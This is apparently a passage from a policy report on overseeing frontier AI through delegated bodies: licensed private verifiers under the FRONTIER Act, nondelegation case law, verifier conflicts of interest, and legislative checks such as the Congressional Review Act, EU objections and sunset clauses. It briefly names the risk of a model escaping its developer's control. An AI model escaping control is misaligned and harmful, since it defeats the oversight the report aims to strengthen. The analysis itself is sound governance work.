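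The Commission can still combine the advantages of standards and codes, because it has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It could make the request on condition that CEN and CENELEC publish the minutes, successive drafts and the names of the experts' employers. They could refuse, but the Act lists refusal among the grounds for common specifications, which the Commission could write itself.

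## Can licensed private verifiers decide how models are tested?

Europe's standards committees and its code-of-practice process are each meant to produce one text for a whole group of companies. The FRONTIER Act would let several private firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), each propose their own way of assessing models. A government official would license the firms with adequate proposals, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed firm.

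The design resembles the regulatory market that legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describe in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government sets the outcome it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the outcome, and government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

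Suppose a government wanted driverless cars to kill no more than one person per 200 million miles. Each carmaker would hire a private regulator, which could choose among simulations, track tests and software inspections. If the cars under one regulator exceeded that limit, officials would see it in the accident figures and could act.

The FRONTIER Act's outcome is much harder to police. Verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard with no numerical threshold, so they would help define the outcome as well as how to reach it. Catastrophes are also too rare to show which verifiers do good work. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has an 82% chance.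 Officials would therefore have to judge verifiers mainly by their methods.

### What an applicant would have to show

Only developers in the bill's top tier would need a verifier. The assessment would cover models that a company uses internally as well as those it releases. To get a licence, an applicant would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan, which the U.S. House of Representatives text requires to cover:

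- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- the technical qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it would use.

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Current testing methods cannot meet a strict reading of the second requirement, so the Under Secretary would probably have to read it loosely or grant no licences.

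The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that the plan was materially misleading, that the verifier had seriously departed from it or lost its independence, or that the verifier's methods were outdated. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a client's model fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out.

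That last defence sensibly rewards verifiers for reporting problems, but it may also encourage them to report too many. A verifier could protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness, which might make the important one hard to find. The regulations must provide for expert panels on particular risks to advise on licensing, and such a panel could distinguish useful warnings from those included only to protect the verifier.

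### Reports, replies and the 72-hour referral

A verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would also have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information had overturned an earlier favourable finding, or that its recommended fixes would no longer be enough. The days in the table are counted from when the developer receives the report.

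| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do | Day 14 | Day 7 |
| The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Day 21 | Day 14 |
| The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary | Day 30 | Day 21 |

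The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, because this exchange would be too slow.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days. Section 5, which sets up the system, does not require this for supplemental reports. The public could therefore read in March that a company's safeguards were adequate and never learn that the verifier reversed that finding in April. A freedom of information request would probably fail, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials. Congress could fix this by extending the publication rule to supplemental reports.

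The verifier's recommendations would have little legal force of their own. A court could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a response. But under the wording of section 5, a developer that responded on time and rejected the recommendations would not break any duty that carries a fine. The regulations might add a duty to comply, but without one, officials would have to use other powers against that developer.

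### When a private body may help to govern

The system is easier to defend in court because its recommendations carry little force. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US government may not give public power to a private body that no agency supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two coal cases.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with miners and bound smaller producers to the result. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the interests of the people making the rules could conflict with those of the businesses they bound. It held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

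Congress rewrote the law so that boards of producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case on phone subsidies, also involved a private body. A non-profit estimates the subsidy fund's expenses and compiles phone companies' revenue projections. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the rate the companies pay into the fund. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's work. The Court replied that the FCC's approval was enough, however readily given, as long as the non-profit's recommendations could not take effect without it.

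That test is easy to pass, since an official who signs without reading would seem to satisfy it. Such a signature doesn't help a citizen who wants someone to answer for the decision. The FCC also had control beyond its power to sign, because it appointed the company's board and approved its budget.

### The horseracing cases

A dispute over thoroughbred racing could change how much regulatory power private bodies may hold. In 2020 Congress recognised a private non-profit body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to police doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Four of its nine board members come from the industry. The Authority proposes rules, investigates suspected violations and imposes penalties.

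In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found the original law unconstitutional because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law and could not rewrite the authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) note in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that the new wording is almost identical to that in the laws on self-regulation in the securities industry.

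The amendment largely settled the dispute over rulemaking, but not the one over enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, and those courts disagreed again.

The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled on 11 June that the enforcement provisions were unlawful. The horseracing authority can open an investigation, impose a fine or sue without asking the FTC, and a penalty takes effect at once unless an official suspends it. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but the judges thought that was too late. A trainer facing an expensive case might settle before any official looked at it.

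The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court covering Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's power to review penalties afresh and to write rules restricting the authority's investigations. Because the challengers attacked the whole law, they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The judges left harder questions for a case about an actual penalty.

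The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. That request and the other parties' petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Berry (2026) raises another constitutional objection in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Berry argues that if Congress gives a private entity government power, its directors must be appointed in the same way as federal officers.

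### Who decides at each step

An AI verifier would have much less power than the horseracing authority. It could not fine or sue anyone, and officials and courts would still make the most serious decisions.

| Decision | Who would make it | Does an official have to agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for assessments | The Under Secretary, by regulation | An official makes the decision |
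| A verifier's first set of tests | The verifier proposes them | Yes, the Under Secretary must approve the plan |
| Later changes to those tests | The verifier, using the updating method in its plan | Not expressly |
| Which verifier to hire | The developer | No, but the verifier needs a licence |
| Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate | The verifier | No, but the finding is only an opinion |
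| Which records the verifier needs | The verifier | No, but only a court can penalise a refusal |
| Whether to suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | An official makes the decision |

The first set of tests fits *Consumers' Research* well, because it has no effect until the Under Secretary approves it. Later changes are less secure. The plan must explain how the verifier will keep its methods current, and if the Under Secretary approves that explanation, the verifier could apparently replace a benchmark without further approval. The system would gain most of its speed from these replacements, since tests for frontier models can become useless within a year, but they would also give a private firm the most freedom to change what a developer has to pass.

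Congress could keep most of the speed by requiring a verifier to notify the Under Secretary of each new test and giving the official 30 days to reject it. In the meantime, the verifier could use the new test alongside the old one. This would give an agency a real chance to intervene, which the FTC lacked when it first received the authority's rules.

The power to demand records could also face a legal challenge, because the Fifth Circuit treated investigation as an executive function. A verifier could reasonably respond that a developer who refused would pay nothing unless an attorney general sued and a judge agreed.

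*Carter Coal* should also be less of an obstacle than it might seem. The mining companies in that case were making rules for their competitors, whereas a verifier has to be independent of the AI industry. That independence would matter legally as well as for the quality of testing, because if one developer secretly funded a verifier that assessed its rivals, the arrangement would start to resemble the one the Court rejected in 1936.

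As drafted, the system would probably survive a legal challenge, even in the Fifth Circuit. It would be more vulnerable if Congress amended the bill to bar developers from releasing a model without their verifier's approval. A verifier could then keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, so Congress would need to have a government official confirm or reverse each refusal, ideally before it took effect.

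Confirming a refusal properly would be hard. Sauer and colleagues defend the horseracing law with the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The authority watches a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. A biological weapons assessment is harder to check. Repeating a trial with dozens of novices might take months, so an office without its own laboratory would mostly have to trust the verifier.

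### Why the securities model is hard to copy

Some AI companies and lawmakers favour a "FINRA for AI". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. A single such body for AI could employ well-paid specialists and update its tests much faster than a government agency.

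The Cato Institute argues that Congress can't simply copy the self-regulation of stock exchanges. In 1934 Congress gave the exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's power to approve or change the private bodies' rules and review the punishments they imposed. The private bodies survived, but federal officials controlled more of what they did.

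Constitutional law also favors government review of private regulators' decisions. Nearly every brokerage has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could bar a developer from releasing models would face the same demand for government review. Each layer of review would reduce the time that self-regulation was supposed to save.

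The Cato Institute also objects to giving one organisation the power to write tests, investigate, judge and punish. It would divide the work among specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. A body for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would set the thresholds for coverage and a minimum standard for every evaluator. An agency would make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

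The FRONTIER Act already follows much of this advice, because it has verifiers make assessments and leaves enforcement to officials. It does not divide verifiers by subject, though a verifier may subcontract to specialists and remains responsible for their work. Dividing them completely would suit the bill poorly, because a benefits test compares the good a model does with all the catastrophic risk it creates, and a body that studied only pathogens could not make that comparison. There is also no obvious agency to handle risks such as a model escaping its developer's control.

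### Who chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own verifier from those with licences, and would presumably pay it. A verifier that wrote a severe report might lose the client to a more lenient rival. FINRA's members, by contrast, cannot switch to a more lenient equivalent.

Invented figures can illustrate a verifier's temptation to be lenient. Suppose it earns $20 million a year from each of three developers and expects to keep each of them for ten years. A severe report on one developer carries a 25% chance of losing that client's $200 million, an expected loss of $50 million. A lenient report could cost the verifier its licence, and with it all three clients, worth $600 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds about 8%.

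If the Under Secretary repeated one assessment in ten, and each repeat had an even chance of exposing leniency and ending the licence, a lenient assessment would carry a 5% risk of losing the licence, which is too low to deter leniency. Repeating one in five would raise the risk to 10%. A verifier with a single client has less to lose, so deterring it would take a 25% risk. Many assessors would write honest reports regardless of the money, but the firms that employ them still have to win contracts.

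Credit rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, with the banks that sold mortgage securities paying for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that, so the conflict of interest does not account for all of the downgrades.

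Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it was not. The factories then reduced their pollution.

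The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than judging a frontier model. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for AI, because a verifier can bias a difficult judgement with less risk that a second inspector will prove it wrong.

### How far the bill's safeguards would help

The bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, including disclosure of their funding. It sets stricter rules directly for the separate auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, and neither side can hold a financial interest in the other. Section 5 does not repeat those bans for verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have to add them by regulation. Even then, a verifier paid a fixed fee would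 face pressure to please a developer that could hire someone else the next year. A minimum contract of several years, which the developer could end early only with the Under Secretary's consent, would reduce that pressure.

Revoking a license is a severe penalty, and officials may hesitate to use it when there are few verifiers. In 2002 Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed after it was convicted of a crime connected with the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with KPMG, another of the five, over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large firms. If only two verifiers could assess a frontier developer, an Under Secretary would face the same difficulty. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients,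 would be easier to use, but section 5 provides fines only for developers.

The threat of lawsuits would do little to keep verifiers careful. The bill protects a licensed verifier from liability for a catastrophe unless an injured person, or the family of someone killed, proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Even with that proof, a verifier that followed the rules and the Under Secretary's guidance would be immune. Some protection may be justified, since few firms would take on work that might expose them to a trillion-dollar claim. Congress could instead make verifiers liable for gross negligence but cap the damages, which would give them some reason to be careful.

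The bill also orders GAO, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they have enough capacity and how independent they are. GAO could spot developers repeatedly moving to the most lenient firm, but it could only make recommendations. Its first report, due a year after the bill became law, would come too early to cover much licensed activity. Even if the Under Secretary published the licensing rules on the 180-day deadline, they would not take effect for another 60 days if they counted as major. If the first licence came 90 days after that, GAO would have about a month of licensed activity to study, or none if the rules went through full White House reviews.

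Regular inspection has a better record, though an imperfect one. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. The board tends to pick risky audits, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Two decades of inspection had still not made careful audits routine, but investors would have known much less about audit quality without the inspections.

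Aircraft certification shows the risk of a public regulator relying too heavily on private inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of manufacturers carry out much of its safety work, and commercial flying became extremely safe under that system. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that the FAA had failed to oversee Boeing properly. It cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. AI verifiers would be outside firms, which is an improvement, but their clients could still pressure them.

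The FRONTIER Act would allow this kind of inspection by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The provision does not limit the job to the verifier that made those findings, so a second firm could repeat part of the work without warning. Congress could require such checks on a random sample of reports each year, have the Under Secretary choose the second verifier, and pay it from fees on all top-tier developers.

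Randomly assigning a verifier to every assessment would remove almost all of the reward for leniency, but verifiers would then have less reason to compete on quality or price, and that competition is the main attraction of a regulatory market. More firms would also see each developer's most sensitive systems. If developers instead chose their verifiers for routine work, and assigned competitors repeated only a sample of the assessments, fewer firms would see those systems and verifiers still wouldn't know in advance which of their assessments would be checked.

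## How can legislatures and the public keep control after delegating?

Repeat assessments can show an official which verifiers have been lenient, but they don't help legislators who think the official has set the wrong rule. Legislators can always pass another statute, but they delegated the job because statutes are slow, so they have looked for quicker ways to cancel, approve or time-limit the rules that others make. These tools differ most in what happens when legislators do nothing.

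| Tool | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US legislative veto (unconstitutional since 1983) | One or both houses, to cancel a decision | The decision stands |
| US Congressional Review Act | Both houses and the President, to cancel a rule | The rule stands |
| US REINS Act (proposed) | Both houses and the President, to approve a major rule | The rule never takes effect |
| EU right to object | Parliament or the Council, to block a delegated act | The act takes effect |
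| British negative procedure | Either House, to annul a regulation | The regulation stands |
| British draft affirmative procedure | Usually both Houses, to approve a draft | The regulation never takes effect |
| British made affirmative procedure | Usually both Houses, to approve a regulation already in force | The regulation lapses |
| Sunset clause | Whoever the statute names, to renew a rule or power | It lapses on a set date |

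### Why Congress needs the President's signature

For about fifty years, Congress wrote legislative vetoes into some statutes so that it could cancel an executive decision without the President's approval. The House of Representatives used one to reverse the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former foreign student, stay in the country. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the veto down, holding that Congress can exercise legislative power only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President.

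The Congressional Review Act of 1996 complies with that ruling. Its Senate sponsors, quoted by Cramer (2026), explained that rules "can be surprisingly different from the expectations of Congress or the public". An agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that Congress then has 60 legislative days to use a fast-track procedure to pass a resolution rejecting the rule, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a later statute allows it. If the President vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override.

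GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists 43 overturned rules. Congress and the President overturned 41 of them in the first year after the presidency changed parties: one in 2001, 15 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. The Act achieves very little when a President is defending his own administration's rules. Members of Congress introduced 208 resolutions against 122 rules in 2023 and 2024, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. None became law, and Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 11 that President Biden vetoed.

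Congress would therefore usually need the agreement of the President who can dismiss an AI regulator before it could cancel that regulator's rules. A rule that reaches Congress with fewer than 60 legislative days left in the session gets a new review period in the next session, so voters who elect a new government can get recent rules reversed. But by the time a new government takes office, Congress could normally no longer use this procedure to cancel a rule made early in the previous President's term.

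### What a cancellation would do to AI rules

The ban on reissuing a similar rule could hinder agencies that have to keep revising their tests. Courts have only begun to interpret it. In 2017 Congress cancelled a long privacy rule from the Federal Communications Commission that included a section on data breaches. The commission issued a separate rule on breaches in 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld it in August 2025 by comparing the whole of each rule. The dissenting judge compared the new rule only with the old section on breaches and found little difference.

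If Congress cancelled a package of AI rules because it disliked one pass mark, then on the dissenting judge's reading the agency might be unable to reissue the parts that nobody had opposed. The agency could reduce this risk by issuing the pass mark as a separate rule, which would also let Congress vote on it alone.

Congress has recently stretched the Act to cover older documents. If an agency never submitted a document because it didn't consider it a rule, GAO can issue an opinion that the document was a rule, and the review period then begins. In April 2026 this allowed Congress and the President to cancel a Minnesota mining restriction that was more than three years old. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to submit guidance documents so that the review period starts and ends. An AI regulator would be wise to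 submit any list of approved tests for the same reason.

Congress probably couldn't use the Congressional Review Act to overturn some important decisions. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) notes that the Act covers rules but not orders deciding individual cases, so it would be a poor tool against a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. That limit may not be firm, since in 2025 Congress used the Act to cancel three approvals of California's vehicle standards even though GAO and the Senate's procedural adviser had said it didn't apply. Congress might also never receive a private verifier's changes to its own benchmark, because the verifier would not be an agency making a rule.

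### Approving every major rule, or moving the rule-makers

The REINS Act would stop a major rule from taking effect unless both houses of Congress approved it within 70 session days and the President signed the resolution. In an emergency, the President could put a rule into force for 90 days without that approval. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them.

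The democratic argument for the proposal is strong, since members could no longer pass a vague statute and then blame the agency for the result. But either chamber could block a safety rule by ignoring it. This matters for AI because bills on the subject have already been stalling between committee and the House floor. Companies that opposed a rule would only need to keep it off the agenda.

*Separating the Powers in the Administrative State*, a 2026 note in the Harvard Law Review, proposes moving the power to write rules to new agencies under Congress, while the President's agencies would keep the power to enforce them. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission would become two agencies, SEC-L, which would make the rules, and SEC-E, which would apply them. Congress already has agencies of its own, such as the Congressional Budget Office, whose director is appointed by congressional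 leaders. The new agencies would still publish proposals and take comments, and their rules would not need a vote in Congress.

This would give Congress much more control over AI standards than the Congressional Review Act does. But the note accepts that *Chadha*'s reasoning would forbid it, and asks courts to reinterpret or overrule that case and others. It also concedes that separating the experts could make government less efficient, and that rules might change every two years if the House controlled an agency. It considers the efficiency losses minor, but they would be larger for frontier AI, where government already struggles to hire enough specialists for one office.

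### Europe's right to object

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can each block a delegated act or revoke the European Commission's power to make such acts. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do either, so absences and abstentions count in the Commission's favour. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. EU Law Live points out that Parliament can't amend a delegated act or approve only part of it.

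A vote on green investment rules shows how demanding this is. In July 2022 members of Parliament tried to block a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable. They needed 353 votes and got 278, with 328 against. They could have won by 50 votes and still fallen short of the required majority.

Such attempts seldom succeed. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, counted 13 vetoes by Parliament and 14 by the Council from 2006 to 2016, each under 1% of the measures received. The count includes vetoes under an older procedure as well as vetoes of delegated acts. They argue that the power may still matter, because the Commission wants to avoid a public defeat and may change a draft after private talks. That is plausible, but the public can't tell whether private talks led to a good bargain or a missed objection, and lobbyists may have more influence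 when nobody keeps a record.

The AI Act gives the Commission its delegated powers for five years from August 2024 and requires it to report on their use before the period ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months beforehand. A sunset clause would instead end the powers unless legislators renewed them. Parliament has even less control over harmonised standards. It can tell the Commission that a standard falls short of the law, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw it.

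### Britain's experience with Covid-19 rules

British ministers usually make regulations through statutory instruments, and the parent Act determines what Parliament has to do. Under the made affirmative procedure, a regulation can take effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days. An American interim rule can stay in force for years without a vote, so the British procedure gives legislators more control, at least formally.

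The pandemic severely tested Parliament's control over delegated legislation. Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) counts 582 instruments related to Covid-19. Ministers used the negative procedure for 417 of them, the made affirmative for 118 and the draft affirmative for only 44. About 92% became law before Parliament received them. For 228 of the 417 negative instruments, ministers also gave Parliament less than the 21 days' notice required by convention.

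The UK government sometimes needed to make COVID-19 rules quickly, but not always. *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, gives the example of face coverings. The government advised people to wear them on 11 May 2020 and made them compulsory on public transport five weeks later, yet still used the urgent procedure. In September it published a ban on gatherings of more than six people 30 minutes before the ban took effect.

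By the time Parliament debated one set of lockdown amendments, the next set was already in force. In the first year, at least ten sets of regulations had expired or changed before members debated them. Members could not amend any of them, and rejecting one might have caused legal confusion. Rejection is very rare in any case; the House of Commons last voted down a statutory instrument in 1979.

Parliament had written stronger controls into the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It can amend emergency regulations made under that Act, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. Ministers instead made the lockdown rules under a public health Act with weaker controls. They argued that the 2004 Act was for sudden events, and the Act does bar emergency regulations where existing powers would work. Strict limits on one emergency power do little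 good if ministers can achieve the same result through another. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by making its own procedure the only way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

### Do sunset clauses bring real review?

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless someone renews it, while a scheduled review only requires someone to reconsider it. The FRONTIER Act uses scheduled reviews for its compute threshold, so an official could review an outdated threshold and leave it in place.

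In 1976, Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States. The law would close agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and 35 other states soon passed their own. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results, a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived them. Texas kept its system, gave the work to a commission with its own staff, and has since abolished or merged dozens of agencies.

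Legislatures tend to renew security laws that have sunset clauses. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams studied Australian anti-terrorism laws in 2012 and found that sunset clauses had rarely led to serious reconsideration. Australia's parliament gave its security service special questioning and detention powers for three years in 2003, then extended them for ten. The US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 USA PATRIOT Act surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005.

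One of the other two let the government collect business records. Congress had renewed it several times before Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress let the power lapse briefly in 2015 and then ended the bulk collection. The expiry date forced Congress to make a decision about bulk collection, which earlier expiry dates hadn't done because most people didn't know it was happening.

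The House of Commons had to vote every six months on renewing Britain's Coronavirus Act. Members renewed it by wide margins, 330 to 24 and then 484 to 76, but the first vote still gave critics some leverage. On the same day, the Health Secretary promised to consult Parliament on significant national measures and, "wherever possible", to hold votes before they took effect.

Legislators often renew powers routinely, but they sometimes benefit from the deadline. They seem to benefit more when they have staff to carry out the review and new information about how the power works.

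### A test standard that lasts twelve months

Suppose Congress lets an AI agency put a biological-weapons test into force at once, on condition that the test lapses after a year. The agency can renew it only after publishing evidence that it still works. The calendar might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The test takes effect and the agency invites comments |
| 1 March | Comments close |
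| 30 June | The agency answers the comments and corrects any faults |
| 1 September | The agency publishes its evidence for or against renewal |
| 1 November | Outside experts and the public finish responding |
| 1 December | The agency renews or replaces the test, with reasons |
| 31 December | The old test lapses |

If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in the year before the test lapsed. The agency would therefore need the power to replace the test sooner if every new model began to pass it.

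The evidence should compare the test with something more reliable. Suppose the agency runs its quick test on 30 models and a slower trial with novices on ten of them. In the trials, five models give serious help with a weapon, and the quick test caught four of them. If it catches only two of five the following year, anyone reading the figures can see that the test is getting worse.

Congress would have to be careful not to demand more proof than the agency could provide. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches more than 90% of dangerous models, the agency would have to try it on at least 29 of them without a miss, because a test that catches exactly 90% still has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). There may never be that many dangerous models to try. A requirement that strict would end good tests along with bad ones, so Congress would do better to require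 the agency to publish its results, state how uncertain they are and explain why no available test is better.

The law must also say what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If developers were then free to release models untested, they would gain from any delay. Congress could instead keep the duty to test in the statute and require a full trial by an outside laboratory until the agency acted. That would be slower and more expensive than the quick test, so developers would want the agency to finish on time. But an agency could miss the deadline deliberately to obstruct a company, which is a reason to let courts enforce it.

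Annual renewal would take a lot of staff time. If each review took four people three months, renewing 20 standards a year would occupy the equivalent of 20 full-time staff, almost half of the 44 people that CAISI's budget might support. Congress could require annual renewal only for tests that become outdated quickly and set longer renewal periods for duties such as incident reporting.

Each renewal would probably count as a new rule, so Congress would get another chance to cancel it. But a cancellation might also stop the agency from issuing next year's version. Congress could prevent this by stating in the delegating statute that the agency may always replace a cancelled test. However, the Congressional Review Act requires that authority to come from a law passed after the cancellation, so a court would have to accept that the delegating statute overrides the Act because it is newer.

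### What polls can and can't settle

If a test takes effect the day the agency publishes it, the public has no say beforehand. Opinion polls are the quickest way to find out what people want. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. Legislators can take this as good evidence that the public wants government to decide questions of safety rather than leave them to the market.

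A poll showing public support for AI safety rules doesn't settle which rule to make. Someone who supports "rules for AI safety" hasn't chosen between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of disaster, or considered what medical research a stricter limit might delay. A poll also has no legal force, and the people who answer it don't have to defend the result, live with having made the decision, or face removal by voters if the rule turns out badly.

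### Asking citizens who have had time to think

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write recommendations together. Unver argues that AI governance needs this kind of deliberation, with non-experts taking part.

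In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry asked members of the public for advice on deepfake advertisements and other false information online. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people who broadly matched the population. They spent a day in online groups of about ten, discussing proposals and questioning experts. Large majorities supported stronger duties for online platforms. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove scam advertisements. The government was already under pressure to act on fraud, so the discussions may have helped shape the law without being the reason for it.

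Belgium's AI panel had less effect. While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends between February and April 2024. They heard from experts, visited places that used AI and wrote a set of messages for European leaders. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel was too late to change it, and nobody had to act on its advice afterwards.

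Deliberation can change what people want, which is its main advantage over an ordinary poll. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies held eight deliberative polls about how to supply more power. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring more renewable energy. An AI regulator could similarly ask how much delay or cost people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and participants could answer without seeing any dangerous information.

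These groups can't authorise a rule either. If 35 members of a 60-person panel favour a limit and 25 oppose it, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points either way, so most of the public might oppose the limit. With 450 people, the sampling error falls to about five points. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who don't, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the outcome. Nobody elected the participants, so their conclusions are advice to people who can be voted out.

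### Standing panels and paid opponents

Recruiting and briefing a new assembly can take months, which is too slow for an emergency rule. A standing panel would already know the subject. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from past participants, pick topics for larger assemblies and follow up on the assemblies' recommendations. An AI regulator could keep a panel of 100 people, replace a third of them each year and ask for their views during the first 60 days of an interim rule. Regular replacement would make it harder for the regulator or the industry to win over the panel.

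Ordinary citizens are unlikely to notice a technical flaw in a test, so the public also needs experts who don't work for developers. The EU already helps to pay for consumer groups and unions to track its AI standards. In California, groups that represent utility customers can recover reasonable costs from the utility if they make a substantial contribution to a decision by the state's utilities regulator. But small groups have to find the money first, and the regulator they may have criticised decides whether to approve their claims. An AI scheme could pay part of the cost in advance from fees charged to developers and let someone outside the agency judge the claims.

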